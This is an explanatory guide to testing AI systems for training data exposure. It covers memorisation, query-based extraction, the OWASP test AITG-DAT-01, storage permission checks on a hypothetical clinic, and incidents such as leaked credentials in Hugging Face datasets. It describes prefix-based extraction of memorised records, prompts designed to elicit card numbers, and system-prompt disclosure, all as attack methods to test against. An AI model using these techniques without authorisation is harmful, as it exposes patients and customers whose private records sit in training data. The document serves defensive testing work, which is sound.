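# Testing AI systems for training data exposure through storage access and model queries

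## What is training data exposure, and how can it happen?

Training data exposure happens when someone obtains a record from an AI system's training data without having a right to it. The record might be a patient note, a support ticket or a page from a private website. Someone can obtain it by reading the files in which an organisation stores its training data, or by querying the trained model until its output reproduces the record.

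Each route is tested differently. A storage test checks whether an unauthorized person can read stored training data or copies of it. A query test checks whether the model reveals training records when queried. The storage test is ordinary security work, but the query test depends on how language models produce text.

### How training leaves records in a model

Training data is the collection of examples that developers use to set a model's parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine the model's output, and a model often has billions of them. Language models are trained on text, such as web pages, books and computer code, and sometimes an organisation's own emails or case files. Each example is called a training record.

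Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the token that follows in the text becomes more probable after the same run of tokens. It repeats this step across the whole collection of text. Developers usually begin with a very large general collection and may then continue training on a smaller, specialised one, a stage called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning data often comes from an organisation's own dealings with customers or patients, so it is more likely to contain confidential records.

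The finished model produces text one token at a time. It takes a prompt and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt produces the same text. Under sampling, it picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the text varies from run to run.

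The probability of a whole continuation is therefore a product, which Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, use as the starting point for measuring memorisation. For a prompt p and a continuation of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ:

P(y₁ … yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The probability of sampling a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives every token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, the chance of sampling the whole passage is about one in 200. At 0.99 per token it is about 60%, and at 0.5 it is roughly one in a thousand trillion. Sampling will rarely reproduce a long passage word for word unless nearly every token in it is close to certain.

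Training does not produce that certainty for most records. Each record moves the parameters a little, other records move them in other directions, and mostly the general patterns of the language remain. Repetition can produce the certainty, because a notice that appears on thousands of web pages moves the parameters the same way thousands of times. Several passes over a small fine-tuning set can have a similar effect.

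### Memorisation and extraction

A model can also give text a high probability without having memorised it. Almost any capable model will complete "Thank you for contacting" with something close to what a real ticket contains, because thousands of other letters begin the same way. A model has memorised a training sequence when it gives that sequence a higher probability than general predictability explains. By definition, only text in the training data can be memorised, but Cooper and colleagues count near-duplicates as being in the data too, since the model still trained on the content even if the punctuation differs.

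Extraction, a narrower term, means getting the model to reproduce a memorised sequence in its output. Testers commonly split a record in two, give the model the first part (the prefix) and check whether the output contains the rest (the suffix). The match may be exact or near-verbatim, meaning it differs from the record in no more than a small, stated number of places.

A model can memorise a sequence that nobody will ever extract. If training raises the probability of a suffix from one in 10³⁰ to one in 10¹⁵, that very large increase is good evidence that the parameters hold information about the record, but no attacker could send enough queries to see the suffix appear. Not every match is extraction, either. If a tester pastes a sentence into the prompt and asks for it back, a capable model will return it whether or not it was in the training data, so a claim of memorisation needs a comparison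 with similar text from outside that data.

### The two routes in practice

A hypothetical clinic fine-tunes an assistant on 10,000 support tickets that contain patients' names, appointment dates and symptoms. It keeps the tickets in cloud storage and offers the assistant to the public through a chat window on its website.

An outsider can take the tickets from storage without using the assistant. A wrong permission setting, a former contractor's account or a forgotten backup may be enough to expose complete tickets, exactly as the patients wrote them, and possibly all 10,000 at once. There is little doubt that records obtained this way are real.

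In the query route, the outsider types the opening of a likely ticket into the chat window, or asks for examples of past enquiries. *Fuzz AI Files*, a collection for use with the ZAP security scanner, includes ready-made prompts meant to draw out credit card and social security numbers. The outsider usually gets only partial information and can never be sure it is real, because the assistant could invent a convincing ticket, with a name, a date and a complaint about a sore knee, that matches no real patient of the clinic.

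The remedies differ as well. The clinic can correct a storage permission in minutes, but it cannot retrieve copies that someone has already taken. Deleting the tickets from storage does not remove anything the model memorised, because that is in the model's parameters. The clinic would have to retrain the model without the tickets or filter its output, and a filter may miss some cases.

An outsider can also combine the routes. Organisations often keep model files in the same kind of storage as training data. If the outsider copies the clinic's fine-tuned model, they can query it privately for as long as they like, with no filter and no log of the attempts.

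### Leaks that testers can confuse with extraction

Membership inference is the technique most closely related to training data exposure. It means judging whether a given record was in the training data, without recovering the record's content. IBM's *Membership inference attack risk for AI* describes an attack in which the attacker already holds a data sample, queries the model repeatedly and works out from the outputs whether the sample was part of the model's training data.

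That could harm a patient of the clinic even though the attacker already has the text. Someone who has a copy of a message and learns that it was among the tickets also learns that its writer contacted the clinic, which the patient may have wanted to keep private.

Cooper and colleagues point out that a valid claim to have extracted a sequence from a model implies that the sequence was in the training data, but failing to extract it is no evidence that it was absent. Models do not memorise everything in their training data, and a given procedure will not extract everything they have memorised.

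Other leaks have nothing to do with training:

- A system prompt is the set of instructions that an operator places in front of every conversation. If a user persuades the assistant to repeat it, the text comes from the model's current input.
- Another user's chat can appear through a fault in the way a service separates sessions, or in its logs or temporary copies.
- A retrieval store is a collection of documents that the system searches at run time and pastes into the model's input. The model may then quote a document that was never in its training data.

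All three may be serious for a patient whose details are exposed, but the tester has to identify which one was responsible because each needs a different repair. Suppose the clinic's assistant also searches a live database of tickets. If a real ticket appears in a reply, the tester should switch off the search, start a fresh session and try the same prompt again. If the ticket still appears, the model's parameters are probably the source.

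The categories can also change over time. If the clinic later fine-tunes the assistant on its chat logs, yesterday's conversations become training records.

### What access the tester has

How much a query test can find depends heavily on what the tester can access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning with categories for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, and for the stage of the system's life at which they attack. Four kinds of access matter most for training data exposure.

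| Access | What it allows | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Sending prompts, reading replies and counting how often a record appears | Any visitor to the clinic's chat window |
| Output probabilities | Estimating how probable a suffix is without waiting for it to appear | A developer whose interface returns token probabilities |
| The weights | Calculating the exact probability of any suffix after any prefix, with no rate limit or output filter | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
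| The training data | Using real prefixes and checking outputs against the original records | The clinic's own staff |

The difference between the first two rows can be large. If a suffix has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing, a tester who can only query the model will need about 10,000 attempts, on average, to see it once. A tester who can also read the probability of each token can multiply them together to calculate the suffix's probability directly. However, many commercial interfaces return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, or for none. The tester then has to count how often the suffix appears within a query budget, the number of queries that the test plan allows.

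A tester can have access to a model without having access to its training data, or the reverse. OLMo 2, a family of open-weight language models, has a public training corpus, so Cooper and colleagues could test the 32-billion-parameter version on 5,000 Wikipedia passages they knew were in the corpus. Meta lets people download the weights of its Llama 3.1 models but has not released the training data, so an outside tester has to start from text that was probably included. If the clinic fine-tuned its assistant through a supplier's online service, it has every ticket but may never see the weights.

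More access makes a test more sensitive but less realistic. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* warns that many attacks through a model's input are far easier for someone with access to the model's attributes. A tester with the weights and the tickets may therefore find records that a visitor to the chat window could not practically obtain. A test report needs to state what access the tester had and what access the assumed attacker would have.

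### The OWASP test for training data exposure

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that works to improve software security through open-source projects, released version 1.0 of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025. Srivastava writes in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* that the guide is needed because a conventional test of a web application may not reveal whether a retrieval pipeline leaks confidential data or whether someone has poisoned the training data.

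The guide contains 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. According to Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*, the tester begins every test by defining an objective, then carries out the test, interprets the response and recommends a remedy.

AITG-DAT-01, "Testing for Training Data Exposure", is the first of the data tests. OWASP lists it separately from its tests for membership inference (AITG-MOD-04), input leakage (AITG-APP-04), prompt disclosure (AITG-APP-07) and runtime exfiltration (AITG-DAT-02), which broadly matches the division above.

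The developer mastepanoski, in *owasp-ai-testing*, has condensed the guide into instructions for AI agents. The wording there is the developer's and not OWASP's, and it needs some care: the summary advertises 44 tests, while its own report template adds up to 32. It gives the objective of AITG-DAT-01 as finding out whether training data has adequate protection against unauthorised access, leakage and reconstruction throughout its life. To do this, the tester:

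- audits the access controls on training data storage;
- tests for leakage of memorised data through the model's outputs;
- evaluates encryption, both in storage and in transit;
- checks the policies for keeping and deleting data;
- tests the security of backups and archives.

mastepanoski then lists four signs of a vulnerability. They are access to training data without proper authorisation, memorisation that allows someone to reconstruct the data, storage without encryption, and the absence of any policy on retention or deletion.

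Only the first two of these signs point to a way for an outsider to obtain a record. A clinic that stores its tickets unencrypted has a weakness, and one that never deletes them has more tickets that could leak, but neither practice shows that an unauthorized person can obtain one. A tester should record these practices as weaknesses rather than exposures, and would normally assign them a different severity.

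The summary is also much more specific about storage than about the model. Four of its five steps concern how an organisation keeps its data. The remaining step covers all testing through model queries, but it doesn't specify a prefix length, a number of queries or a rule for deciding when a match is too close to be chance. Practical DevSecOps' *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained* does attribute one concrete technique to the guide, planting unique secret tokens in the training data so that a tester can look for them later.

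The time allowance supports the same reading. mastepanoski allots 10 to 20 minutes to all five tests in the data group. A tester who already has an account could review the clinic's storage permissions in that time. Running prefixes from 10,000 tickets through the assistant, along with comparison text that was never in its training data, is a much larger job, and the methods for it come mainly from research on memorisation.

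## How do testers check whether stored training data can be read directly?

In a storage test, the tester first lists every copy of the training data, then tries to open each one as several kinds of unauthorised user. Training data usually has more copies than an organisation's other confidential records, and more people and programs use it.

The tester needs written permission before starting. It should state which stores and accounts the test covers, when the test will take place and what the tester should do if they find a real patient's record. The clinic can give permission only for its own systems, so the tester may need a second agreement to check copies a supplier holds.

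### Why training data is hard to keep closed

Programmers usually test ordinary software on invented data and keep real records in the live system. Model developers can rarely do this, because a model has to learn from real data. According to OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, using real data puts sensitive records in the development environment, so organisations have to protect that environment as they do their live systems.

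Data engineers collect and clean the records, other staff may label them, and model engineers train on them. Outside software also handles them, and OWASP warns that a malicious component in a data-processing library or the training framework could gain access to the training data. Much of this software also has wide permissions. IBM's *Becoming the trainer*, a study of attacks on training infrastructure, describes how an intruder who takes over one component could move on to other systems and steal training data or models.

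Each stage of the work also tends to leave behind a copy of the data, and engineers have little reason to delete earlier copies, which they may need if something goes wrong.

### Listing every copy

The tester asks each group what data it receives, where it puts the data and who gets it next. For the clinic's 10,000 tickets, the answers might produce this list:

| Copy | How the clinic came to have it |
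|---|---|
| Raw files | An engineer exported the tickets from the help desk system |
| Cleaned and labelled set | Staff removed duplicates and marked each ticket with a topic |
| Fine-tuning upload | The training service needed the tickets in its own format |
| Notebooks | An engineer displayed 20 tickets to check them, and the notebook saved them alongside the code |
| Experiment tracker | The software that records each training run kept sample inputs and outputs |
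| Backups | A nightly job copies the whole storage account |
| Logs kept for retraining | The assistant saves its chats for the next round of fine-tuning |
| Retrieval store | The assistant searches past tickets when it answers a question |
| Supplier's copy | A labelling firm received 2,000 tickets |

People can easily forget the experiment tracker because they think of it as a tool rather than a place that stores data. 404 Media's *Thousands of internal AI training datasets, tools exposed to anyone* reports a researcher's warning that exposed machine-learning tools can contain training datasets and sometimes raw data.

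OWASP's *General controls* also lists validation and test data as AI assets. Developers hold this data back to measure how well the model works. A ticket in the test set is not a training record, but it came from the same patients and is just as private, so the tester should include it. The model files belong on the list too, since anyone who copies them can query the model without limits.

OWASP applies the same controls to a retrieval store as to training data, because both affect the model's output. If the store contains tickets that the clinic also used for training, an outsider who reads it has obtained training records. If it contains other documents, the tester should report any access as a separate problem.

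The people the tester asks will all miss some copies. A training job's settings include the folder it read, so the tester can start from a finished model and trace its data. Datadog's *Bedrock custom models should not train from publicly accessible s3 buckets* describes an automated check of this kind for Amazon Bedrock, a service for building on and fine-tuning AI models. The tester can also search the clinic's other storage for an unusual phrase from one of the tickets.

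A good record of the data's movements would save much of this work. In NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend logging where data came from and the path it takes through an AI system. They suggest a ledger that people can add to but not alter. The ledger would still miss copies that nobody logged, such as tickets that an engineer pasted into a notebook.

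### Trying each copy as different people

The tester then takes the list and tries to open every copy under at least four identities:

- An anonymous visitor has no account. The tester sends requests from an outside network without a password or key.
- An ordinary user has the access that any patient gets by registering on the clinic's website.
- An employee without need works for the clinic but has no part in building the assistant. A receptionist or a web developer would do.
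- The assistant's service account is the identity that the software itself uses to open files and call other systems.

The assistant's service account is easy to overlook because nobody logs in with it. The assistant needs its model files and search index to answer patients, but it no longer needs the tickets the clinic trained it on. An attacker who takes control of the assistant can open anything its service account can.

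On Amazon's cloud, AWS, the tester should also try an account that has no connection with the clinic. AWS has a built-in group called AuthenticatedUsers that covers anyone with an AWS account, so AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* classes any permission for this group as public. An administrator could easily take the group's name to mean the clinic's own staff.

Testers need to try to access the files as well as read the permission settings, because several layers of settings can apply to the same files. S3, Amazon's storage service, keeps files in containers called buckets. An administrator can block public access for one bucket, an account or a whole organisation, and S3 applies the most restrictive combination, so a bucket may still be closed to the public even if its own protection is switched off.

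Trying to open the files is not enough either. Suppose a bucket's policy makes it public, but an account-wide block overrides that policy. An anonymous request will fail, but AWS warns that the bucket becomes public again if someone removes the block. The tester should still record the policy as a weakness.

The settings can also interact in less obvious ways. AWS gives the example of a policy that grants access to both a second company's account and the general public. With one of the blocking settings on, S3 refuses the second company as well, because the policy includes public access. If an administrator then deletes the public part, the second company regains its access, and a tester who had tried only that company's account would be left with an outdated result.

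### Proving access without reading patients' records

A tester can prove that a store is open without opening a single ticket. The usual way is to plant a harmless file and try to read that:

1. The clinic places a small text file containing a random string in each store, with the same permissions as the tickets around it.
2. Under each identity, the tester first asks the store for a list of its files.
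3. The tester then tries to open the marker file and nothing else.
4. If the file opens, the tester records the string, the identity, the time and the exact request, and stops testing that store under that identity.
5. The clinic checks that the request appears in its access log, and looks for earlier requests from anyone else.

The tester could only know the random string by opening the file, so knowing it is good evidence that the access worked. Opening the other 10,000 files would prove nothing more about the fault and could itself be a privacy breach. If the clinic wants to know how many tickets could be read, the tester can usually work it out from the file names and sizes in the list.

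File names alone can expose private information. For example, "smith_j_fertility_referral" suggests that someone called J. Smith was referred for fertility care. The tester should therefore treat an open file list as a problem even if the files themselves can't be read, and keep the list out of the main report.

The marker also has to have the same permissions as the real files. Some storage services let administrators set permissions on individual files, so a marker with looser permissions than the tickets would produce a false alarm, and one with tighter permissions would hide a real fault. In a database, the clinic can add an invented entry for the tester to look up. For backups, it has to plant the marker before the backup runs. The marker should stay out of the training set, because invented records in training text are used to test whether queries can draw them out of the model.

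Testers should check for write access by reading the permission settings, which normally show who can write to a store. They should not test it by editing a file, because a careless edit could end up in the next training run.

The access log matters most when the tester manages to read the data, because the clinic then needs to know whether anyone else has read it. Many storage services record file reads only if an administrator has turned on logging. If the clinic turned it on the day before the test, the log can confirm what the tester did, but it can't show whether a stranger read the same tickets last year.

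The clinic may want to leave the marker files in place after the test. Nobody has a reason to open them, so any later request for one is worth investigating. The files can work like small honeypots, which are fake data stores and services that an organisation exposes on purpose to detect attackers. OWASP recommends honeypots for AI systems.

### Common faults and how to fix them

Most failed checks come from a public bucket, a role with too many permissions, a sharing link that lasts too long or a database without a password, and each of these needs a different fix.

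A bucket becomes public when an administrator grants access too widely, either through an access control list, which specifies who may use a bucket or file, or through a bucket policy, which sets rules for the whole bucket. On AWS, an administrator can fix this with Block Public Access, but needs all four of its settings. BlockPublicAcls and BlockPublicPolicy reject new public lists and policies but leave existing ones in effect. IgnorePublicAcls and RestrictPublicBuckets block public access granted by existing ones. AWS recommends turning on all four for the whole account after checking that no application depends on public access.

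According to AWS's *ACCT.08*, Block Public Access is on by default for buckets created since 28 April 2023, so testers should look closely at older ones. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer lists buckets that are open to the internet or to other accounts.

A bucket that AWS classifies as "not public" can still be open to a great many people. If a policy limits access to a range of internet addresses, AWS treats the policy as public only if the range is broader than /8, a size that covers about 16.8 million addresses.

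Block Public Access doesn't restrict people who already have an account with the clinic. They get their permissions from roles, which are named sets of permissions that a person or program can take on. An engineer may give a role access to all storage because working out the exact folders takes longer, and the role then keeps that access. The remedy is to limit each role to the files its users need and delete unused roles. The tester can help by listing everything each role can open, including files nobody has used it to open.

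A sharing link can bypass both of these controls because it contains its own proof of permission, so anyone who has it can open the file without logging in. On AWS, a link works only if the person who created it had permission to open the file, according to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*, and it expires within seven days. Links made with temporary credentials stop working when those credentials expire, which may be much sooner.

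Microsoft's cloud, Azure, calls its links shared access signatures. The kind that Microsoft recommends, which relies on a user's own login credentials, also lasts seven days at most. Other kinds rely on the storage account's master key, and their creator can set an expiry date years away. An administrator can set a maximum lifetime for these links, but according to Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*, Azure by default only logs a link that breaks the rule. The link still works unless the administrator changes the action from "Log" to "Block". If the clinic has an expiry policy, a tester should therefore check which action it uses.

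Even "Block" does not cover certain links tied to a stored access policy. Such a policy is a separate set of rules, kept with the data, that lets an administrator cancel a link early. Microsoft's *Create shared access signatures* recommends using a stored access policy where possible, because the alternative is to replace the account's keys, which also breaks every other link that depends on them.

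The tester usually has to search for these links because they may not appear in the permission settings. Notebooks, code repositories, shared documents and old emails to suppliers are good places to look.

Databases without passwords are a particular problem for retrieval stores. Many of these stores use a vector database, which finds passages similar in meaning to the user's question. Qdrant, a vector database, has its security features on by default in the company's own cloud service. When customers run the software on their own machines, it starts without authentication or encryption, so anyone who can reach the machine over the network can read the data. UpGuard warns that users can also set up Chroma, another vector database, without authentication, which may let anonymous visitors change the data as well as read it.

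Orca Security compares this with the early history of MongoDB, an older database that also had no authentication by default. Researchers found tens of thousands of open MongoDB databases in 2017. The fix for a vector database is to require a key for every request and encrypt the connection. The clinic should also keep the database off the public internet, since only the assistant needs to reach it.

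### How common these faults are

The main figures come from Tenable, which sells cloud security software. Tenable collected them from scans by its own products, so they describe the organisations scanned and may not be typical of others.

Tenable's 2025 report used data from December 2022 to November 2024. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025) describes Tenable's finding that 14.3% of organisations with Amazon Bedrock training buckets had at least one without Block Public Access. Tenable also found that 5% of the organisations that had configured Bedrock had at least one training bucket with overly broad permissions.

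The 14.3% figure is the share of organisations with at least one bucket that lacked Block Public Access, a safeguard against making a bucket public by mistake. Their training data was not necessarily public, because new buckets are private unless somebody changes them, and some of these organisations may have had an account-wide block that covered the bucket. The data begins before AWS made the safeguard a default, so the share may have fallen since.

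Two other figures from the same research are much higher but are weaker evidence of who can read training data. Tenable's *Research Reveals Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable* (2025) reports that 77% of organisations had a default service account with too many permissions in Google's Vertex AI notebooks. On Amazon SageMaker, a service for building and training models, 91% of users had at least one notebook that gave its users full control of the machine. An outsider would first have to break into one of these notebooks, and could then reach any stored data that the notebook's role can open.

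According to Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026), 18% of organisations have seriously over-privileged roles that Amazon's AI services can take on. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 73% of SageMaker roles and 70% of Bedrock agent roles were inactive. Deleting an unused role is one of the easiest fixes because no working system depends on it.

Tenable also found that 53% of organisations had given outside accounts, such as those of suppliers and contractors, a way to obtain excessive permissions, and that 14% exposed more than three-quarters of their cloud resources this way. The data for the 2026 report covers April to October 2025, with AI findings up to December, according to Voice&Data's *Tenable report warns of growing AI exposure gap in cloud environments*.

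These surveys show how often a tester should expect to find a setting that needs attention, but not how often an outsider opened a training record.

### Scanning the contents

Testers try to open a data store using different identities to see who has access. They also scan the files for credentials and personal data to check whether the contents are suitable for the people allowed to open the store.

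A scanner is a program that looks for recognisable patterns. Credentials are often the easiest to find because they have a fixed form. Many AWS access key identifiers, for example, are 20 characters long and start with AKIA. Payment card numbers contain a check digit, which lets the scanner reject about nine in ten random numbers of the right length. Phone numbers, email addresses and health service numbers also follow patterns, though these vary between countries.

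Free text is much harder to scan. A scanner may miss a ticket that mentions "the head teacher at the village school" and her medication, even though her neighbours would recognise her. Software that recognises names and places will catch more of these cases but also raise more false alarms. Someone with permission to see the tickets should read a random sample of those the scanner passed as clean, to estimate how much it misses.

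The scanner needs access to everything, so the clinic should run it inside its own systems. Its output should give the file, line and type of data without repeating the data. If it finds a password or key, the tester should tell the owner, and should not try to log in with it unless the written permission covers that. The owner should cancel the credential straight away. Deleting it from the file is not enough, because other copies may still contain it.

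A dataset that is meant to be public can still fail this check. Suppose the clinic publishes 200 sample questions to help researchers improve medical assistants. The file passes the access test because anonymous visitors are supposed to be able to open it. The scan then finds a patient's mobile number in one question and the password to the clinic's ticket database in a notebook published with the questions. The password is more urgent because it may let a stranger open a store that had passed every other check.

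ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively* covers a separate Tenable survey, which found sensitive data, including passwords and access keys, in 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage. Tenable collected the survey data between October 2024 and March 2025. The survey covers cloud storage of all kinds, so the rate for training data could be higher or lower.

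### The clinic's results

The clinic keeps most of its data on AWS and its labelled set on Azure. A test of its stores might produce the results below. "Opened" means the tester read the marker file.

| Store | Identity tried | Expected result | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tickets | Anonymous visitor | Refused | Refused |
| Raw tickets | Web developer | Refused | Opened |
| Cleaned and labelled set | Anonymous visitor with a link from an old notebook | Refused | Opened; the link expires in 2031 |
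| Fine-tuning upload | Assistant's service account | Refused | Opened |
| Experiment tracker | Receptionist | Refused | Saw file names but could not open the marker |
| Nightly backup | Unconnected AWS account | Refused | Refused, but only because an account-wide block overrides a public policy |
| Logs kept for retraining | Registered patient | Refused | Refused |
| Retrieval store | Anonymous visitor | Refused | Opened without a password |
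| Retrieval store | Assistant's service account | Allowed | Opened |
| Labelling firm's copy | None | Refused | Not tested, as the firm had not agreed |
| Published sample questions | Anonymous visitor | Allowed | Opened; the scan found a phone number and a password |

The tester should fill in the expected results with the clinic before the test begins. Otherwise, staff may decide afterwards that the web developer was supposed to have access.

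The retrieval store is the most pressing problem, because anyone on the internet can read it. Strangers can also read the labelled set, but only if they have the link, so the clinic needs to find out who could see the notebook. The developer and the service account have access they don't need. A stranger would have to take over one of their accounts first, but a dishonest developer could just download the tickets.

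The tester keeps the labelling firm's row in the table even though it has no result, because without that row a reader could assume that every copy had been tested.

After the clinic makes its repairs, the tester repeats the same requests under the same identities. The tester should also confirm that the assistant and the engineers can still do their work, since staff who lose access they need may soon create another sharing link.

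### Controls that reduce the risk

OWASP and the government agencies both recommend controls that would have prevented several of these results. The most relevant control in OWASP's AI Exchange is to keep data in separate areas, each with its own access rules. OWASP suggests areas for data from outside sources, application development, data engineering, training, and data collected from the live system. The clinic's web developer would then have an account in the application area but no access to the raw tickets.

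OWASP also recommends encryption, monitoring and giving each person only the access their work requires. Where the technology allows it, an organisation can use confidential computing, which hides the data even from the engineers training the model. Another option is federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own records. This makes all the data less likely to leak at once but makes a partial leak more likely, because there are more places to attack.

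Of the ten practices in the joint government guidance, the ones that help most to prevent someone from reading the clinic's tickets are classifying data by sensitivity and controlling access to it, encrypting it, masking personal details, and securely erasing drives before reusing them. Most of the guidance concerns models that go out of date and attackers who alter training data. Several of the practices, such as digital signatures, are meant to detect changes and would not stop someone from reading the tickets.

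The agencies recommend encrypting stored data with a standard called AES-256. This protects the tickets if someone steals a disk, but a cloud service will often decrypt a file automatically for anyone who has permission to open it. The web developer in the clinic's test would therefore have read an encrypted ticket as easily as an unencrypted one. Encryption adds a barrier to this access only if the clinic controls the key separately and the developer has no permission to use it.

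Masking replaces personal details with invented ones that look realistic. If the clinic masks its tickets before making the labelled set, a leak of any later copy does less harm, including the copies in the notebooks and at the labelling firm. Masking before training also limits what the model can memorise.

The NSA and its partners also advise organisations to repeat their checks whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and to protect that feedback as carefully as the original training data. This applies to the clinic's saved chats. Each round of fine-tuning on them will create new uploads, notebooks and backups, so the tester should list the copies again each time.

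## What have exposed training data stores contained?

Documented cases have exposed passwords, identity documents, staff messages and customers' chats. Three faults explain most of these cases: the store was readable by people who should not have had access, the publisher left private data in a store meant to be public, or the store contained a working key to another system, which could give readers access to much more than the store itself held. One incident can involve several of these faults, and each needs its own repair.

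### Working keys in public datasets

In the largest search so far, Truffle Security scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and training data (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). The company, which makes software for finding leaked passwords and keys, searched 187 million files totaling 7.6 petabytes (7,600 terabytes). It found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. Credentials include passwords and API keys, which are strings that one program sends to another to prove it has permission.

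Anyone may read these datasets, so the fault lay in their contents. Ayrey gives details for several types of credential:

| Type | Number working | What they opened |
|---|---|---|
| Database logins | 8,594 | Databases with 3.5 TB of data in total |
| Google Cloud service-account keys | 8,557 | 3,811 cloud projects |
| Mailgun keys | 5,654 | Accounts for sending email, 2,470 of them tied to a customer's own domain |
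| AWS keys | 3,343 | Amazon cloud accounts; 907 keys could list storage buckets |
| GitHub keys | 349 | Accounts on a site for sharing code; 223 keys could change the owner's code |
| Docker Hub keys | 318 | Accounts that publish packaged software for others to run |

These types make up only about 12% of the total, and many of the keys in the table gave access to little of value. Half of the MongoDB databases held less than 2.8 MB, and these often had names such as "test". But 94 databases were larger than 1 GB, and the biggest held 617.7 GB.

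The GitHub and Docker Hub keys are few but may be the most dangerous, because someone who uses one to change a widely used program can affect everyone who installs the next version.

### How Truffle Security checked the keys

A string that looks like a key may be an invented example from a tutorial, or its owner may have cancelled it years ago. Truffle Security's scanner, TruffleHog, first identifies what kind of credential a string might be, out of more than 800 kinds that the company says it recognises. It then tries to log in. For example, it uses an AWS key to look up the key's account with Amazon, or a database password to connect to the database. If the service accepts the credential, TruffleHog counts it as live.

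The researchers then estimated how much data some of the keys could reach. They queried the services for database sizes and storage statistics instead of opening files. The AWS keys led to at least 185 TB of storage, but that could include images from public websites. The researchers confirmed that 51.7 TB was in buckets whose owners had blocked public access, which is better evidence that the data was private.

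A live result is much stronger than a pattern match, but it holds only for the moment of the check.

### From one password to 393 GB of identity records

One password led to the records of inVOID, a New Delhi company that checked people's identities for finance, gaming and dating businesses, among others. Truffle Security's *Millions of India KYC Records Exposed by a Leaked Database Key* traces its path:

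1. In May 2019, someone put a small web application in a public GitHub repository. One of its files contained the username and password for a MongoDB database.
2. People who compile datasets of public code copied the repository, and the password ended up in at least four datasets on Hugging Face.
3. Truffle Security found the password there and tried it. It still worked, and the database accepted connections from the public internet.

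The login gave access to 143 databases totaling about 393 GB. The largest collection, "governmentCheck", contained 16.1 million documents. The researchers opened individual records and found unmasked identity document numbers, which some records combined with personal details and data from face checks. This account does not fit Ayrey's earlier statement that the company read no stored data.

Ayrey also estimates that the exposed data covered about 3.7% of the world's population. The estimate relies on a statement by Bureau, the company that bought inVOID, that its platform had verified more than 300 million identities. Truffle Security did not confirm that this database held all of them or claim that each document describes a different person. The evidence supports the claim that a very large number of identity records were exposed, but not that they belonged to 300 million people.

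The training data contained only the password, not the identity records. The owner had to cancel the password and should also have closed the database to the public internet. Ayrey writes that Truffle Security warned the affected parties and their providers before publishing.

### How a leaked key spreads

Dataset compilers often start from someone else's dataset, filter it and publish the result, so any key in the original is copied too. Ayrey found 44% of the live credentials in more than one dataset and 19,380 of them in ten or more. The Stack, a large collection of public source code, and its derivatives contained 51,571 live credentials.

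Chat logs can also contain keys. Someone pasted a key for Infura, a service for blockchain software, into a ChatGPT conversation. The conversation ended up in WildChat, a public collection of chats, and from there the key spread to 1,131 datasets and 10,162 places in their files.

Hugging Face works with Truffle Security to scan files for credentials. According to Ayrey, the platform emails the publisher whenever a new public upload contains a live credential, and for customers on its Enterprise plan it cancels exposed Hugging Face keys automatically. However, every live cloud or database credential that Ayrey could trace belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher, who can delete the file but usually cannot cancel the credential.

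Truffle Security had earlier found the same problem in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training. ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found* describes a search of the December 2024 archive, which held 400 TB from 2.67 billion pages. The search found 11,908 working credentials, according to Daily Security Review's *12,000 API Keys and Passwords Found in AI Training Datasets*.

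Both scans found roughly 30 live credentials per terabyte. The similar rates are probably a coincidence, because the Common Crawl figure is for compressed data and Hugging Face holds many copies of the same text. In both scans, the keys came from web pages whose developers had written them into the code, where any visitor could find them. Common Crawl copied those pages unchanged.

Truffle Security argues that Common Crawl is not to blame and should not have to remove the keys, since its purpose is to record the public web. Ayrey also does not blame the people who publish datasets on Hugging Face, but advises them to scan their files before publishing. That seems sensible, because although a key on an obscure web page is already public, a copy in a popular dataset is easier to find and remains there after the developer corrects the page. TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in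 AI training dataset* reports that after the Common Crawl scan, the researchers notified the companies whose keys they had found and helped them fix the problem.

### The Microsoft sharing link

In 2023, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, were searching the internet for misconfigured storage when they found a GitHub repository where Microsoft's AI researchers offered image recognition models to the public. The repository provided an Azure sharing link for downloading the models. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that the link gave access to the whole storage account, including 38 TB of private data.

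The private data included backups of two employees' computers, in which Wiz found passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 Microsoft employees. Wiz calls the public material training data in its summary, although the repository's instructions were for downloading models. Neither company suggests that anyone used the private backups for training.

Anyone with the link could also change and delete files. An attacker could have replaced the published models with versions that ran malicious code on the computers of people who downloaded them.

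Microsoft's researchers first published the link in July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, someone extended it to October 2051. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, after it had been public for nearly three years, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later.

Microsoft (2023) confirms the main facts and adds that the link exposed no customer data. It also admits that its scanner had detected the link, but the company wrongly treated the alert as a false positive. Microsoft fixed that error and extended its scanning of public code on GitHub to catch any link that grants excessive permissions or stays valid too long.

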